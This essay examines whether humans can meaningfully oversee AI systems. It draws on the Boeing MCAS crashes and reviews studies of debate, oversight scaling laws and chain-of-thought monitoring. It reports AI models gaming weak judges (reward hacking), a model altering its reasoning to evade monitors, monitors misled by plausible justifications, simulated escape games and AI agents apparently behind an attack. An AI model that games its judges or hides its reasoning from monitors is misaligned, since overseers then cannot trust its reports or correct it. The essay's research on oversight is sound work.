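A person can sometimes override a system they do not understand, as the crew of Lion Air flight 043 did when they stopped MCAS without knowing it existed. To do so reliably, a person must notice that something is wrong, know enough to choose a response, and have a working control and time to use it.

The crews on the two accident flights lacked some of these, even though MCAS was a simple program. The Lion Air 610 crew did not know enough to identify the cause, and the Ethiopian crew's cutout switches could not bring the stabilizer back. Boeing could have closed part of this gap with a few sentences in the manual. Nobody may be able to write such sentences about an AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues say that even simple questions, such as why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in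 practice.

### What makes control meaningful

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight exists to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power: they can change what the system does, or at least its effects
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and how to reduce it
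- self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or bored person may not manage
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk

Causal power does not include what the researchers call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. Time is not a separate condition, but a lack of it can undermine the actual conditions. A person who has only a split second to override an output may as well have no override.

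According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer can know enough to prevent harm without understanding everything about the situation. They also argue that an overseer who has this knowledge, the power to intervene and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a company can't fairly blame an overseer who had no working control or no way of knowing about the fault.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look beyond the person at the controls. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted humans to keep control but nobody had defined what that meant. In their view, meaningful control requires more than a person being present or pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

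They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and to behave differently if those were different. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. MCAS had a similar defect because it responded to one vane's reading whether or not the aircraft's nose was too high.

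Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The condition can fail even when everyone is competent. The philosophers describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, on the MAX, Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS could do and relied on pilots to stop it, while the pilots were responsible for the flight and had never heard of it.

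The person who overrides a system therefore doesn't have to be the one who understands it. A driver who doesn't know how cruise control works can still have meaningful control of the car, because engineers understand the system and the brake works as the driver intends. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. Boeing made it impossible for pilots by removing MCAS from the manuals.

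### When stopping needs no understanding

A factory worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague can hit the stop button without knowing anything about the robot's software. Sterz and colleagues count this as effective oversight even if the worker acts within a split second. Unlike someone who presses a button when a light comes on, the worker can see the danger and doesn't depend on a warning from the machine.

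Understanding a system matters less when stopping it costs little compared with the harm it could cause. Suppose stopping costs C and would entirely prevent a harm that costs H. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of harm is greater than C/H. If stopping a production line costs $500 and an injury costs $1 million, the worker should press the button whenever the chance of an injury is above 1 in 2,000, so almost any suspicion is reason enough to press it.

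Now suppose an AI system assigns ambulances, and switching it off would cause delays half as harmful as the fault the supervisor suspects. The supervisor should switch it off only if the fault is more likely than not. Judging that takes much more knowledge of the system, or at least a second source of information about where the ambulances are going.

Stopping can also be dangerous. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air. The EU's AI Act requires, where appropriate, a stop procedure that leaves the system in a safe state, but for some tasks no state is safe unless people are ready to take over. Gaube and colleagues call this handover and rank it as the least demanding form of effective oversight, below catching errors and a partnership that outperforms either the person or the AI alone. Even so, the person has to know what is going on when they take over, and a company whose staff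 no longer know how to do the work can't safely switch off the AI that does it.

A stop button is also useless against harm that nobody sees. A hiring system may reject qualified women more often than qualified men without any single rejection looking wrong. Harm may also be over before anyone looks for it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its AI agents were probably behind an attack on 11–13 July, but the company did not trace the attack to them until 20 July.

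### Can AI help the overseer?

"Scalable oversight" refers to ways in which people or weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

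In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject that few of them knew. Participants chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or consulting a single AI adviser. With the debate, the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With the single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

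Debate therefore helped, but guessing would have scored 50%, and about two in five participants were still wrong after reading it. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

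Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured the gap in ability between the judge and the system under review. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model criticised or endorsed the solution. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much the second copy's argument improved the judge's score compared with hearing only from the solver. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

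| Task | Stronger model and judge | Solved alone | Gap in points | Effect of the critic in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
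| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The size of the gap does not predict the benefit, since two pairs with almost the same gap, about 8.5 points, had very different results. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the same condition probably applies to people, since a doctor who repeats an AI system's explanation without checking it gains little from it.

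Debate may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. The weaker model could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Without a critic, the trained model became better at getting wrong answers accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

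With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers they had verified. Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge. But the researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because in early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The judge favoured length.

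The prospects look worse when the gap in ability is wide and the stronger system is trying to win. Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) had AI models play four games in which one model oversaw another that was trying to defeat it. They measured the gap in Elo points, a chess rating in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if a chain of increasingly capable overseers bridged it in steps.

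The estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of finding a secret opponent, 10.0% for spotting hidden behaviour in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Every step in a chain of oversight has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time work together only 73% of the time. These are simplified games, and a role-played escape may differ from a real one. Still, even the success rate for debate is far below what aviation requires of a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

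Other methods change what the judge has to do. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of models, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but made stronger judges' results about 3% worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept an AI system's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim gets through. If that limit is one in five and the checks are independent, a false claim passes three checks at most once in 125 times. The person doesn't have to understand the AI system, but someone has to devise checks that don't all fail for the same reason.

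### Can people still read an AI system's reasoning?

Many AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and have people and other AI systems monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. The text gives an overseer some insight into a system whose internal workings nobody can follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) describes this monitoring as a promising but imperfect safeguard and warns that it might be fragile.

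OpenAI's account of its own models changed during 2026. In March, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this weakness as reassuring because it makes it harder for a model to hide anything in its reasoning. In September, the company released GPT-6 Astra. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra altered its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of tests with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

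OpenAI says that Astra could evade its monitors, but that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That finding is less reassuring than it would be for a model that is easy to monitor, because some violations may be hard to detect when the model's written reasoning is unreliable.

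In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. Its researchers relied on how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it controls what it writes, two indirect measures that they call imperfect.

Reading an AI system's reasoning can even make oversight worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible justification may have misled it, much as convincing citations seem to have misled doctors. OpenAI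 did not say how many cases this covered or why the monitor did worse, so the figures should be read with caution. In other studies, reasoning revealed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

The institute also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. An AI monitor, like a second angle-of-attack vane, adds little protection if the same fault affects both it and the system it checks.

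Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline in how well people can monitor AI systems. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage made three models easier to monitor after earlier training had made them harder. It may not work as well on a commercial system such as Astra, and companies would have to choose to use it. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying and extending its new design until nobody can read how AI systems reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

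### Is a human overseer still the right safeguard?

Some researchers believe that overseers can keep up if AI helps them. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate uses the stronger model to assist the judge, so the help should improve as the model does. The experiments support this to some extent, but they use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judge. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their results apply where nobody can look up the answer, which is where overseers most need help.

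Others expect oversight to become nominal, with a person approving everything and understanding little of it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Mitchell and colleagues fear the same outcome for AI agents, although they want developers to design agents around the overseer's needs rather than give up on human oversight. The CORA experiment and the low success rates in three of Engels's four games support this concern. But people have done much better when they had independent information and enough time, and the pessimists have not shown that developers can't provide both.

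Engineers could instead limit what the system can do, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS, so that safety depends less on anyone noticing a fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a self-driving car that can't safely deal with cyclists could have its own lane. They would still regard this as human control, exercised by the road's designers. A limit works at any speed and doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, but somebody has to foresee the hazard. That was possible for MCAS, which had one function, but it is much harder for an AI agent that people use because it can handle tasks its developers never thought of.

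The strictest view is that nobody should use a system for a task if people can neither oversee it nor limit the damage it can do. Bainbridge took a similar view of some industrial plants in 1983. Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI should not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Developers sometimes hold systems back. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept many of its internal uses of Astra paused until they met stricter security requirements.

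The main objection to banning AI systems that people don't understand is that people would lose useful ones. Doctors can't fully explain how an AI system reads a mammogram, yet screening with one found more cancers in the Swedish trial. A ban on all such systems would therefore be too broad, but the case for withholding particular powers from them is more convincing. A company might let an agent that nobody fully understands do routine work but not let it delete the company's backups, because a person who discovered a mistaken deletion couldn't undo it.
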